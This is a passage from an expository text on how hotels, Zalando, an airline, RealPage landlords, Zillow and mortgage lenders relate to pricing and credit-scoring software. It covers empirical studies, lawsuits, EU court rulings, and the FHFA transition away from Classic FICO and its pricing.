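The result depends heavily on the forecast. If the software had forecast 30 bookings at £140 instead of 27, it would have chosen £140, for a profit of £3,600. A hotel that charges £120 learns how many guests book at £120 but not how many would have paid £140. To check the forecast, it would have to try both prices on similar nights.

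### Nine hotels

Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023), in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied nine hotels that got price recommendations from the same European firm. The hotels were family-run, mostly at resorts, and had about 50 rooms each. The data covered about 14 months and included almost 6 million daily records of prices and recommendations, plus about 60,000 bookings. Managers could accept recommendations with one click, but to set different prices they had to open another screen and type in each one.

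On average, the software changed its recommendation for a given room and date every seven days, but managers changed the price only every 35 days. When they changed a price that had matched the previous recommendation, they copied the new one exactly 84 per cent of the time. Across all the data, the average was about two-thirds.

When a recommended price had moved by more than 10 per cent, managers who changed their price copied the recommendation 95 per cent of the time. This is surprising, since one would expect people to look harder at a large change. In Aghion and Tirole's model, for instance, the boss takes over when the stakes are high. Garcia and colleagues' explanation is that only managers with time to spare attend to small changes, and they may work out a price of their own, while large changes also draw in busy managers, who only have time to accept the recommendation.

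Managers who typed in their own prices moved them by an average of 0.72 per cent for each 1 per cent change in the recommendation, as if they expected the software to overstate the change needed. In the model that Garcia and colleagues fitted to the data, the software does overstate changes, by a factor of 1.2, so it recommends a 12 per cent rise when its own information supports 10 per cent. The supplier advertises the extra revenue its customers earn, so it wants managers to update prices often, and they are more likely to act on a bigger recommended change. But a manager who copies the recommendation moves the price too far.

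Garcia and colleagues did not have access to the algorithm, so they inferred the exaggeration from managers' behavior, assuming that the managers had guessed its size correctly. Managers who wrongly suspected exaggeration might have behaved in much the same way. The factor of 1.2 is therefore an estimate from a model, and only the supplier's code or records could confirm it.

The model also estimates what would happen if the hotels let the software set every price. It assumes that the loss from a wrong price grows with the square of the error, so a price £20 off costs four times as much as one £10 off. Compared with never changing prices, managers who received recommendations reduced this loss by only 1 to 2 per cent, after counting the effort they spent. Full automation would have reduced it by 4 to 36 per cent, depending on the hotel. About 80 per cent of the gain came from changing prices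 more often.

The software did not know more than the managers could have found out. In the model, the best price changes by *x* + *y* + *z*, where the software knows *x* and the manager can discover *y* and *z* with some effort. If the software sets the price alone, the share of the loss that remains is

(σ²ᵧ + σ²_z) / (σ²ₓ + σ²ᵧ + σ²_z),

where each σ² measures how much that part varies. At the hotel with the most to gain from automation, the software could see about 36 per cent of the variation in the best price. The manager could have discovered the other 64 per cent, but finding it out took time that she rarely had. The software was superior to a busy manager, which was the alternative the hotel actually had.

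The managers could still refuse the software's recommendations. They could ignore the software for weeks, and usually did, so on most days a room's price was one that the manager had left unchanged. The recommendations effectively determined most of the price changes, but a manager had to log in first. Full automation would remove that step, along with the chance for somebody to notice an absurd price before guests see it. The value of that chance is not included in the simulation, which is based on the assumption that the software keeps working as it did during the study.

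### Overrides at Zalando

At Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, software sets prices unless someone intervenes. Each week it forecasts demand for every product in every country at 15 levels of discount. It then picks the discount, from zero to 70 per cent, that should earn the most profit while meeting a revenue target. Rules limit the size of the discount and weekly price changes.

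Category managers, who each specialise in an area such as men's outdoor sportswear, can then override the software, but only to lower a price. They may know about a new trend that has not yet shown up in the sales data. But they apply the same discount in every country, while the software can choose a different one for each. Other managers approve these overrides in batches that can contain thousands of products, and look only at the overall level of discount. During the period studied, overrides accounted for about 7 per cent of daily prices and 15 per cent of revenue.

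Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, 2024) tested the overrides by blocking some at random. Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando. The first experiment covered about 32,000 products in 12 countries for 15 days, and the category managers did not know about it. Overrides were ranked by how the profit margin the company's software predicted at the manager's price compared with the margin it predicted at its own price. The experiment included only the worse half.

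Blocking these overrides raised prices by 30 per cent, cut revenue by 60 per cent and raised profit by 237 per cent. The percentage increase in profit is so large partly because these products must have been earning very little at the managers' prices.

The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days and blocked overrides whatever their rank. Among the products that managers had tried to discount, prices rose by 14 per cent and revenue fell by 38 per cent, but profit did not clearly change. Across all products, neither revenue nor profit clearly changed, because managers had left most prices alone.

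Blocking overrides had no clear effect on profit overall, but blocking those in the better half of the ranking reduced it. Blocking those in the worse half seemed to increase profit, though that result could have been chance. So the managers had information that the software lacked, but they also gave many discounts that lost money.

Both experiments were short, which may have made the software look better than it was. Clothes that don't sell during a 15-day test may need a deeper discount at the end of the season, so a manager who was right to cut prices early to clear stock would still look wasteful in the results.

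Huelden and colleagues suggest that Zalando could block only the overrides its software predicts will do badly. This would probably raise profit, but the software would then help determine when people may overrule it. An override is most valuable when the forecast has missed something, which is also when the software's ranking of overrides is least reliable. Zalando could guard against this by letting through a random sample of low-ranked overrides and checking whether managers start to do better than the ranking predicted.

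Few owners can check their software as well as Zalando can. Zalando could compare two prices side by side because a wrong price on a pair of boots does little harm and is easy to correct. A bank can't test its software this way, because it would have to get half of its balances wrong on purpose.

### An airline where nobody picks the fare

At a hotel or at Zalando, a person can choose a particular price. *Organizational Structure and Pricing* (Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues, 2021) studies a large American airline where nobody chooses individual prices. The anonymous airline gave the researchers its internal forecasts and the code of its pricing program. Their data covered 300,000 flights on 470 domestic routes over two years.

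One department at the airline decides where to fly and with how many seats. The pricing department draws up a menu of possible fares for each route, and the revenue management department forecasts demand. The program combines their work and sets how many seats to offer at each fare. The fare a passenger sees is the cheapest one that still has seats.

Programs like this go back to a rule that Ken Littlewood devised at the British airline BOAC in 1972. Suppose the airline can sell a seat today for $100 or hold it for a business traveller who might pay $250 later. It should sell today only if the chance of finding that traveller is below 100/250, or 40 per cent. A higher forecast of demand raises that chance, so the program holds back more cheap seats and the fare on offer goes up.

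The revenue management department estimated that many fares on the pricing department's menu were so low that the airline would earn more by raising them. It couldn't change the menu, so it inflated its forecasts to compensate. The program was also flawed because it did not account for competitors' fares and priced each flight as if passengers could not choose the next one instead.

Correcting only one department's work would not have helped. In simulations, Hortaçsu and colleagues removed the fares that were too low but kept the inflated forecasts, and separately changed the forecasts but kept the menu of fares. Neither change was profitable, because each department had adapted to the other's habits and to how the program worked.

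Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues then simulated an airline that set every fare as a single, fully rational decision-maker would. The calculation is so large that they could run it only for some routes without a competing airline. Revenue was about 14 per cent higher than under the airline's real method. Leisure travellers would have gained too, but business travellers would have paid more. In the version they published later, *Organizational Structure and Pricing* (2024), the airline and its passengers together were still better off under the real method.

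The airline owns its program and can change any part of it. But to get better fares, it would have to change the menu, the forecasts and the program together, and no single department had the authority to do that. The forecasts also make the program harder to check, because a deliberately inflated forecast is a poor guide to whether the fares are right. All the major American airlines divide the work this way, as do some hotel chains, cruise lines and car rental firms.

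### RealPage's recommended rents

RealPage, a Texas company, is the largest American supplier of software that recommends rents to apartment landlords. The US Justice Department and several states sued it in August 2024 and added six large property managers to the case in January 2025. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes the plaintiffs' allegation that RealPage used landlords' confidential data, such as new leases and expected vacancies, to recommend rents to those landlords' competitors.

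The amended complaint, printed in the Federal Register (2025), also alleges that RealPage discouraged landlords from declining its recommendations. Its main products allegedly made it easy to accept a recommendation and slower and harder to decline one. RealPage also allegedly pushed clients to use "auto-accept", a setting that puts a recommended rent into effect without anyone reviewing it if it falls within certain limits. The company's pricing advisers allegedly acted as a further check on property managers who might have refused.

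The hotel software also made accepting a price easier than setting a different one, which Garcia and colleagues described as a convenience for busy managers. They chose hotels that were not next door to another of the supplier's clients, partly to avoid any question of collusion. RealPage's clients, by contrast, often competed for the same renters. According to Multifamily Dive, the Justice Department alleged that the landlord Greystar gave a competitor, Willow Bridge, its standard auto-accept settings.

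The software's limits allegedly pushed rents up as well. It used competitors' rents to calculate a normal range for each type of apartment. According to the complaint, recommendations could go above the range but not below it. Suppose the range is $1,800 to $2,200. If the model calculates $1,750, the software recommends $1,800, but if the model calculates $2,250, the software recommends $2,250. The recommendations average $2,025, while the model's calculations average $2,000.

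RealPage denied breaking the law and said that landlords were always free to reject its recommendations. The American Antitrust Institute, a group that campaigns for stronger competition law, agrees that landlords could refuse. But its *Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026) argues that refusing was difficult and time-consuming, and that widespread use of the software raised rents above the competitive level.

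RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing. Many of the terms in the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) concern who controls the rent:

- RealPage may not prevent, discourage or impede a landlord from rejecting or overriding a recommendation, or reward anyone for accepting one.
- A landlord who uses auto-accept must set its limits individually, including the largest rise or fall in rent.
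- Limits on daily changes must be the same in both directions, and the landlord chooses the percentage.
- Landlords must be able to let recommendations fall below the floor by as much as they can exceed the ceiling.

The settlement also bars RealPage from using competitors' confidential data when it calculates a rent, with narrow exceptions. It can still train its models on some of this data if it is at least a year old and does not come from a current lease. A monitor will check compliance for three years, which the government can extend by up to 18 months. The Justice Department can also inspect the code. The judgment lasts seven years, though the government can end it after four.

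Landlords can still record why their staff rejected a recommendation. A building manager who has to justify each refusal to head office may keep accepting most recommendations, even though RealPage no longer discourages refusals.

A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The settlement did not end the states' case. Illinois announced on 2 October that the court had refused to dismiss the states' claims (Illinois Attorney General, 2026, *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage*). That ruling lets the case continue but does not decide whether the allegations are true.

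Renters had also sued RealPage and about 50 large landlords. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that in October a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million. The District of Columbia's separate case was due to reach a jury on 29 March 2027, but the judge has cancelled that date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

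### Did the landlords lose control?

Landlords can gain from giving up some of their freedom to set prices, provided their competitors do the same, even though a landlord who accepts every recommendation seems to have handed its pricing to RealPage.

In an invented example, two landlords each own 110 similar apartments. If both charge $2,000 a month, each rents out 100 apartments and takes in $200,000. If both charge $2,100, each rents out 97 and takes in $203,700. But if one charges $2,000 and the other $2,100, the first rents out 108 and takes in $216,000, while the second rents out 86 and takes in $180,600.

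Each landlord does better by undercutting the other, so if both choose freely they end up at $2,000. If both let the same software set the rent at $2,100 and rarely override it, each earns $3,700 more a month. They have less say over their own rents, but the software helps them reach their goal of making money. Automatic acceptance matters to competition law because a landlord can charge more if it expects its competitors not to undercut it.

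If the allegations are true, the landlords used RealPage to gain power over renters, so the renters' loss does not show that the landlords lost control. On the landlords' side, the staff of individual buildings probably lost some control. A building manager with ten empty apartments might want to cut the rent, while head office would prefer to wait for a tenant who will pay more. The pricing advisers and auto-accept settings would then help head office control its staff.

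The landlords' position was also weaker because they could not easily tell what rent the model would have recommended without their competitors' data, though they could see the recommended rents and compare them with how many apartments they let. Leaving RealPage might also have been hard. The government alleged that its huge store of confidential data made it difficult for other suppliers to compete without collecting similar data. This resembles Arthur's increasing returns, since each new client made the product more useful to the others.

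Large landlords could apparently stop using RealPage when they had a strong enough reason. WSOC-TV reports that Greystar agreed in its settlement with several states not to use RealPage to set rents. Greystar manages more than 820,000 apartments and other rental units, according to Courthouse News, so few landlords would have found the change harder. Changes in its rents and vacancies afterwards would show how much it had relied on the software.

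The landlords may have misjudged the legal risk. An owner that follows a recommendation remains responsible for the price, and the class settlements were expensive. But it is hard to say whether the software cost the landlords more than they gained, because that depends on how much it raised rents, which no court has decided at trial.

### Zillow Offers

Zillow, an American property website, had much more reason than the landlords to regret its prices. It was already well known for the Zestimate, its automated estimate of a home's value. In 2018 it launched Zillow Offers, a business that bought homes, made minor repairs and resold them. To make an offer, it had to predict what a home would sell for several months later.

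In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032. House prices had risen very fast that spring, but their growth then slowed. On 2 November, Zillow announced that it would close Zillow Offers, its home-buying business, and cut about a quarter of its staff. It wrote down its homes by $304 million, or roughly $31,000 for each of the 9,800 or so it owned at the end of September. The home-buying business lost about $880 million that year.

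Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed house prices, which he said were far less predictable than the company had expected. Its forecasts had been wrong in both directions, and homes sold earlier in the year had earned more than it planned.

Former employees and shareholders who sued the company put more of the blame on managers. In their account, Zillow was buying too few homes in early 2021 and falling behind its competitor Opendoor. Managers responded with Project Ketchup, a campaign in which they added money to the pricing model's offers and made it harder for the company's pricing experts to lower them. The shareholders alleged that Zillow had hidden this from investors.

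Both accounts could be true, because a push for volume makes forecasting errors more expensive. Suppose every home is worth $300,000 and the model's offers are $15,000 too high half the time and $15,000 too low the other half. The model is right on average, but homeowners are more likely to accept the high offers. If they accept 80 per cent of the high offers and 20 per cent of the low ones, Zillow overpays by an average of $9,000 per home it buys (0.8 × $15,000 − 0.2 × $15,000). If managers then add $6,000 to every offer to buy more homes, the average overpayment rises to $15,000, even if the mix of accepted offers stays the same.

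Opendoor's results suggest that Zillow's own model or its managers' decisions made its losses worse. Opendoor used similar methods and bought even more homes than Zillow in the third quarter of 2021. It lost about $662 million that year, but it did not have to write down the value of its homes on anything like Zillow's scale. But Opendoor's loss grew to more than $1 billion in 2022, when rising interest rates hurt the housing market, so Barton also had a point about the risks of the business.

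If the shareholders are right, Zillow's managers had plenty of power to change what the software produced but used that power badly, so a rule that people must be able to override an algorithm would not have helped. The company might have done better if its pricing experts had kept the power to lower an offer, or if somebody outside the buying team had compared offers with recent sales every week.

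Zillow also had an independent check that the Post Office lacked, because every sale showed what a buyer would pay for a home. But as in Wiener's bottle factory, the information came too late. It arrived months after Zillow bought each home, and the company had bought thousands more in the meantime.

But Zillow was able to stop. It paused new offers about two weeks before it announced the closure, and finished selling the remaining homes the following year. It still had its website, which earned most of its profits from estate agents' advertising. No supplier could prevent the closure, and customers could sell their homes to other buyers.

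## Does a lender that relies on a credit score still make the decision?

Zillow could close its home-buying business because no other company depended on the prices its model produced. A mortgage lender has less freedom to stop using a credit score, which estimates how likely somebody is to repay. The lender uses the score to decide whether to lend and at what price, but the insurers and investors who later take on part of the risk use it too. In the United States, the best-known scores come from FICO.

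### How a scorecard works

The traditional way to calculate a credit score is a scorecard, a table that gives applicants points for facts about their finances. Statisticians work out the points from old loans whose results they already know. They put the total on a convenient scale with the formula

score = offset + factor × ln(odds),

where the odds are the number of borrowers who repay for each one who doesn't, and ln is the natural logarithm.

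Suppose a lender wants 600 points to mean odds of 30 to 1, and every 20 points to double the odds. The factor is then 20 / ln 2 = 28.85, and the offset is 600 − 28.85 × ln 30 = 501.9. A group of borrowers with odds of 60 to 1 gets 501.9 + 28.85 × ln 60 = 620.

The logarithm lets the lender add points instead of multiplying odds. A fact that doubles the odds is worth 20 points, and one that quadruples them is worth 40. A very small scorecard, with invented points, might look like this:

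| Fact about the applicant | Points |
|---|---|
| Everyone starts with | 540 |
| No late payment in the past two years | 40 |
| Uses less than 30 per cent of her credit card limits | 20 |
| Oldest account is more than ten years old | 20 |

An applicant with all three advantages scores 620, and about 1.6 per cent of such applicants will default. If she has missed a payment, she scores 580 and her odds of repaying fall to 15 to 1, a default rate of about 6 per cent.

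A credit score determines who gets a loan only once the lender chooses a cut-off. A lender that earns $500 on each repaid loan and loses $10,000 on each default needs odds of repayment better than 20 to 1, or a score of about 588. If it starts to worry about the economy and expects to lose $20,000 on each default, it raises the cut-off to 608.

The lender can also check the score against its own records. Out of 10,000 borrowers with 620 points, about 164 should default. If 300 do, the real odds of repayment are about 32 to 1, and the group should have scored 602. This check is slow because loans take months or years to go bad, and it leaves out the people the lender turned away.

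FICO keeps its exact formula secret, but it publishes rough weights, such as 35 per cent for payment history and 30 per cent for the amount owed. Lenders can compare its scores with decades of loan results. Scorecards are among the easiest statistical models to understand, so if lenders lose control by using them, complexity is not the main reason.

### A car lender that gained control

A credit score can give a lender more control. *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending* (Einav, Jenkins and Levin, 2009) examines a company that sold used cars on credit to people with low incomes or poor credit records. Its interest rates averaged close to 30 per cent, and fewer than 40 per cent of its borrowers repaid in full.

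Until June 2001 the company did not look at applicants' credit histories. Staff at each dealership asked about income, family and work, but formally recorded few of the answers. Every buyer had to put down at least $600. The company then introduced its own scoring formula and tied the minimum down payment to the score. The riskiest applicants now had to put down as much as $1,500, and fewer of them bought a car. Safer applicants could borrow more and buy better cars.

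Profit rose by roughly $1,000 per loan, on loans that averaged about $9,000. Stricter terms for risky applicants and larger loans for safe ones contributed about equally. The score was far from perfect, but it was accurate enough to make sorting borrowers worthwhile. In its first year, 50.3 per cent of borrowers in the safest third repaid in full, compared with 30.5 per cent in the riskiest third.

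The company had spent several years developing and testing the formula, and it could change the formula or the down payments without anyone's permission. Because it collected the repayments itself, it would soon have seen from its own accounts if the score predicted repayment poorly.

The dealerships' managers may have fared differently, because the company's headquarters began to make finer decisions about loan terms and left less to local judgement. In the 2009 draft, Einav and colleagues found little evidence that this made the dealerships' profits more alike. The version published in 2013, *The impact of credit scoring on consumer lending*, reports that profits did become more alike, and suggests that scoring may have made up for differences in how well dealerships judged their customers. If so, dealerships that already judged customers well had less to gain from the score.

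The study compares one company's results before and after the change, a period when the American economy was slowing. Einav and colleagues adjusted for local unemployment and house prices, and the gain remained. They looked at only one year of lending under the new system, so they could not tell whether staff who no longer had to judge applicants gradually became worse at judging them.

### How mortgage lenders came to share a score

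Most mortgage lenders could not do as the car company did, because they planned to sell their loans. Lenders sell many American mortgages to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which Congress created to buy home loans, bundle them into securities and guarantee the payments to investors. To sell to them, a lender has to describe the borrower in terms they accept.

In *From New Deal Institutions to Capital Markets* (2009), the sociologist Martha Poon traced how this led to a single score. FICO had developed its general-purpose scores for consumer credit, such as credit cards, not specifically for mortgages. In 1995 Freddie Mac recommended them to mortgage lenders. It advised a basic review of applicants who scored above 660, a fuller review between 620 and 660, and particular caution below 620. Rating agencies, investors and lenders to riskier borrowers then took up the same scores.

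Poon describes the result as a move from "control-by-screening" to "control-by-risk". Lenders had tried to keep bad risks out, and a loan officer mainly decided whether to approve a loan. With a score, the lender could also accept a bad risk and charge more for it. An investor who had never met the borrowers could compare thousands of loans by their scores and decide what to pay for them.

In *FICO's Royalty Pricing, Role and Adoption in the Mortgage Industry*, FICO attributes more of its score's adoption to the market. It points out that lenders had already made the score a standard for consumer credit before Fannie and Freddie adopted it. Mortgage applications account for only about 1 per cent of the FICO scores that lenders use in decisions, and most lenders use the score even for mortgages they don't sell to Fannie or Freddie. This is good evidence that lenders find the score useful,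 but weaker evidence that they are free to use another, since a lender that keeps a loan today may want to sell it later.

### What lenders stopped asking

A lender that can sell a loan on the basis of a common credit score has less reason to find out other things about the applicant. A loan officer may learn, for example, that the applicant's employer is about to close a factory, or that a relative will help with the payments. Economists call this soft information because it is hard to put in a database and pass on. It helps a lender avoid losses on loans it keeps, but an investor who sees only the score and a few other figures will pay the same price for a loan whether or not the lender gathered soft information.

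In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (2015), Uday Rajan, Amit Seru and Vikrant Vig studied American mortgages made to riskier borrowers from 1997 to 2006. Over those years, lenders sold more and more of these loans to investors. In the late 1990s, a borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value explained only a few per cent of the variation in interest rates. By 2006 they explained almost half. Lenders were apparently increasingly basing rates on information that investors could see.

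Rajan, Seru and Vig then built a statistical model from the early loans and used it to predict defaults on the later ones, but it predicted too few. The errors were largest for borrowers for whom soft information mattered most, such as those with low scores and little proof of income. Falling house prices from 2006 also caused defaults, but a general fall does not easily explain why the model did worst on these borrowers.

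A credit score can become inaccurate even if its formula doesn't change. Suppose half of the applicants with a certain score have secure jobs and a 2 per cent default rate, while the other half have insecure jobs and a 12 per cent default rate. A lender that asks about jobs makes 90 per cent of its loans to the secure group, so 3 per cent of its loans go bad. If it stops asking, it lends equally to both groups and 7 per cent go bad. On the earlier scale, that increase is equivalent to a drop of about 26 points, though each borrower's score is unchanged. The 3 per cent rate depended partly on the loan officers' questions, but anyone looking at the data would have attributed it entirely to the score.

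Benjamin Keys, Tanmoy Mukherjee, Seru and Vig tried to isolate the effect of selling loans in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (2010). They compared borrowers just above and just below a score of 620, because investors were more willing to buy loans above that line. On the scale used here, one extra point improves the odds by only 3.5 per cent, so borrowers just above the line should have defaulted slightly less often. Yet among loans with little proof of income, those just above 620 defaulted about 10 to 25 per cent more often. Keys and colleagues concluded that lenders had checked these borrowers less carefully because they expected to sell the loans easily.

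Ryan Bubb and Alex Kaufman offered a different explanation in *Securitization and Moral Hazard* (2014). Lenders had followed Freddie Mac's advice to be more careful with borrowers who scored below 620, whether or not they meant to sell the loans. Extra care weeds out some bad borrowers, so people who get a loan with a score of 619 will be safer than those who get one with 620. Bubb and Kaufman found groups of loans in which defaults jumped at the cut-off although lenders were no more likely to sell loans above it. Keys and colleagues had already replied to an earlier version of this argument. They said the share of loans sold was the wrong measure, because lenders could sell loans above 620 faster and more easily.

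Both sides agree that lenders looked less carefully at applicants with scores above 620, but they dispute why. If Bubb and Kaufman are right, lenders may have been sensibly saving effort, since a closer look costs money and finds fewer problems among people with better scores. Keys and colleagues' explanation is that lenders had little stake in what a closer look would have found. Either way, the score determined how much anyone learned about an applicant, so it influenced even the decisions that a person made.

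Lenders that sold their loans quickly were still reaching their own goal, at least for a time, but the investors who bought the loans had lost a way of checking them. New Century, one of the largest lenders to risky borrowers, relied on being able to pass on a risk it no longer examined closely. But buyers could make a lender take back loans that went bad very early, and this helped to bankrupt New Century in April 2007.

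### When the score counts as the decision in law

European courts have had to rule on who makes the decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to important decisions that a computer makes alone. The right has exceptions, for example when the person has explicitly consented, but even then they can usually ask for a human to step in.

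In SCHUFA (C-634/21), a lender had refused somebody credit after receiving a score from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score. SCHUFA described its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and maintained that it merely supplied information and the lender made the decision. The German court that heard the case thought that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

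The EU Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Otherwise, applicants would often be unable to get the score explained. The lender usually does not know the formula, and SCHUFA, the German credit agency that calculated the score, would not have to explain it because it had not made the decision.

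This test is based on what lenders do, much like Aghion and Tirole's idea of real authority. The right to refuse a recommendation is weak evidence of who decides, since the hotel managers had that right but copied most of their price changes from the recommendations. A lender could check who decides by looking at applicants just below its cut-off. If staff review 1,000 of them and approve two, the score determines the outcome, but if they approve 200, the staff have real authority. Only the repayments will show whether they use it well.

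The ruling is consistent with a lender following a score and still having control. A bank that tests a score on its own loans, sets the cut-off to suit its finances and then applies it to everybody has made a decision about thousands of people in advance. It may reach its goals more reliably than if its staff argued over each case. But the court was concerned with the position of the applicant, who has nobody to persuade.

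A second ruling, C-203/22 in February 2025, dealt with what the applicant can find out. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of how the firm had used her data to reach the result. The firm could not just hand over a complicated formula, but it could be enough to explain how different data would have changed the result. If the firm believes that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

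Explaining a score is easy with a scorecard. The applicant with 580 points could learn that the missed payment lowered her score by 40 points, and that without it she would have passed the lender's cut-off of 588. It would be harder with a model in which the effect of a late payment depends on hundreds of other facts. The ruling gives rights to applicants, not lenders, so a bank that wants to understand a score it buys still has to negotiate with the supplier.

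### Why the old score lasted so long

A lender that sets its own cut-off may still have no choice about which score to use. For decades Fannie and Freddie accepted only one version, known as Classic FICO, according to *Credit Scores*, a history by their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA). In 2018 Congress told the agency to set up a way of approving newer scores. In 2022 FHFA approved two, FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0, which comes from a company owned by the three big credit bureaus. Both scores use records of rent payments, where these exist, and look at how a person's debts have changed over time instead of on a single day.

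FHFA originally wanted lenders to supply both new scores with every loan and planned to let them use credit reports from two bureaus instead of three. The ABA Banking Journal reported in October 2022 that the agency expected the work to take several years. FHFA first aimed for early 2024, then moved the date to late 2025 after objections from the industry and Congress, according to HousingWire's *2025 Housing Market Forecast*. In January 2025 it dropped that date without setting another.

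Many systems had to change together. *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T* (Once, 2026) lists the programs that assess applications, the platforms through which lenders deliver loans, the prices Fannie and Freddie charge, and the financial rules for mortgage insurers. Investors had to adjust too. *Securitized market stepping up preparations for new scores* (Sinnock, 2026) reports that in June 2026 bond market participants were still working out how the new scores compared with Classic FICO and setting temporary policies for rating securities. A lender gains little from a better score if the mortgage insurer's prices don't account for it, and the insurer has no reason to change its prices until lenders use the score. This is a form of the lock-in that Arthur described, except that a regulator could tell everyone to switch.

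Everyone also needed evidence of how the new scores would have performed on old loans. FHFA had Fannie and Freddie publish ten years of VantageScore data in July 2024. The equivalent data for FICO 10T had to wait for an agreement with FICO in December 2025 and came out in July 2026. *Inclusive Credit Scoring Nears Reality After FICO, FHFA Strike Agreement* (National Mortgage Professional, 2025) described the agreement as removing a major obstacle. The market therefore could not properly compare the replacements until FICO, which supplied the old score, cooperated.

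The records for both new scores leave out the 2008 financial crisis. They begin in April 2013 because the bureaus' earlier data on how debts change over time are unreliable. On its *Mortgage Direct License Program* page, FICO argues that Classic FICO is "the only score proven through a stressed environment", and that banks, insurers and rating agencies have built their rules on how it performed. FICO expects these institutions to need more capital if they rely on VantageScore, since nobody knows how that score would behave in a crisis.

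There is a gap in the evidence, but it also affects FICO 10T, which FICO recommends. Classic FICO's record in the crisis is also less reassuring than it sounds. Rajan, Seru and Vig found that models using this kind of score failed in those years because lenders had changed how they chose borrowers. A long record is most useful if people keep using the score in the same way.

FICO says stability is another advantage. It promises that a score will be the same in 20 years, and criticises VantageScore for removing medical debts from its model after Fannie and Freddie had tested it. A fixed formula makes loans from different years easier to compare and spares lenders surprises. But it also slowly goes out of date, and a lender that wants it to improve has to wait for a new version and then for everybody else to accept it.

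### How the switch finally began

FHFA broke the deadlock in July 2025, when it dropped the requirement for two scores, at least for the time being, and said lenders could choose between Classic FICO and VantageScore 4.0. It left the rules on credit reports alone to keep the change cheap and simple. Some lenders began delivering loans with VantageScore in April 2026, and on 9 September FHFA opened the option to all lenders. Baynes (2026), in *FHFA clears the decks for FICO 10T implementation and Classic FICO retirement*, counts roughly 14 months from the announcement by FHFA's director, Bill Pulte, to general use.

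Fourteen months is fast compared with the previous seven years, which suggests that technical difficulty only partly explains the delay. Pulte pushed hard for the change, and he also benefited from the testing and data publication that his predecessors had begun. Anyone starting from nothing would probably take longer.

FICO 10T will take longer. Under the plan that FHFA published on 24 November 2026, a few lenders will try it in December 2027, more will join in April 2028, and all lenders can use it from September 2028, when Fannie and Freddie are to stop accepting Classic FICO. If FHFA meets these targets, Classic FICO will have stayed in use for ten years after Congress opened the way to replacing it. The Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages for the government, will accept both new scores from 1 January 2027.

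Lenders have taken up VantageScore quickly. According to company figures reported in *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market* (Rodriguez, 2026), its share of the mortgages that went into securities rose from 5 per cent in September to more than 20 per cent in October. It appeals to lenders partly because they can choose which score to use for each loan. Since 30 September, Fannie and Freddie have used the same table of fees for FICO and VantageScore, so a borrower whose VantageScore is higher pays less if the lender uses that one. Desmond Smith, an executive at the large lender United Wholesale Mortgage, told Mortgage Professional America about borrowers with a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708.

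If 20 points double the odds, as in the example scorecard, a difference of 66 points means odds almost ten times as good. Both scores describe the same borrower, so either one of them is badly wrong or the same number means different things on the two scales.

Letting lenders pick the higher score creates a problem even if the two scores are equally accurate. Suppose each is 20 points too high half the time and 20 points too low the other half, independently of the other. The higher score will be too low only when both are, which happens a quarter of the time, so on average it will be 10 points too high. If a loan's score suggests odds of repayment of 60 to 1 but is 10 points too high, the actual odds are about 42 to 1. Fannie and Freddie would then charge too little for the risk, even though neither score had become less accurate.

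FHFA has said it will develop safeguards as needed. Investors could watch for the problem themselves if they saw both a VantageScore and FICO scores for every loan. Pulte said in September that all Fannie and Freddie securities would carry both, according to Jackson, Acharya and Gillison's Reuters report, *US regulator says credit scoring firm FICO increasing prices for borrowers*.

### What FICO charges

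As long as lenders had no alternative, FICO could raise its price without losing their business. For 2025 it charged the credit bureaus $4.95 for each score in a mortgage application, up from $3.50. Lenders usually bought one score from each of the three bureaus, so FICO received $14.85 for each applicant. The bureaus and the firms that resell their reports added their own charges.

FICO defends the price as a small part of the bill. By its figures, the three scores made up about 15 per cent of what a lender paid for a bundle of credit reports and scores, and about 0.2 per cent of the roughly $6,000 a typical borrower pays in closing costs. It had also charged almost the same amount for decades, because its contracts with the bureaus prevented it from raising the price. It considers the new price fair given how many companies use the score after the loan is made.

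These arguments show that FICO's charges do little harm to any one home buyer, but not that a lender could have refused to pay more. A lender also pays for applicants who never take out a loan. FICO's argument from value is also awkward because much of a common score's value comes from everybody else using it, and the lenders, insurers and investors created that part themselves.

For 2026 FICO let resellers bypass the bureaus. Lenders could pay $10 per score, which FICO said was the bureaus' average price in 2025, or $4.95 per score plus another $33 per score for each borrower whose loan went through. For one applicant with three scores, the flat price comes to $30, while the other option costs $14.85 if there is no loan and $113.85 if there is. The second option is therefore cheaper only for a lender that completes fewer than about 15 per cent of the applications it scores. It also covers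 the fees for reissuing a score, which this comparison leaves out.

American Banker's *FICO's new pricing program met with cautious optimism* reports that the bureaus' trade association called the programme another price increase. FICO presented the $10 option as no increase for lenders. The lender's price may have stayed the same while FICO took the amount that the bureaus used to add. The association was not neutral, since its members were losing that income and owned FICO's competitor.

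Competition has since brought much lower prices. Equifax, a credit bureau, will charge $1 for VantageScore 4.0 until the end of 2027 (Nunes, 2026, *Equifax holds $1 VantageScore 4.0 price through 2027*). FICO has offered its own newer score for $0.99, plus $65 if the loan goes through.

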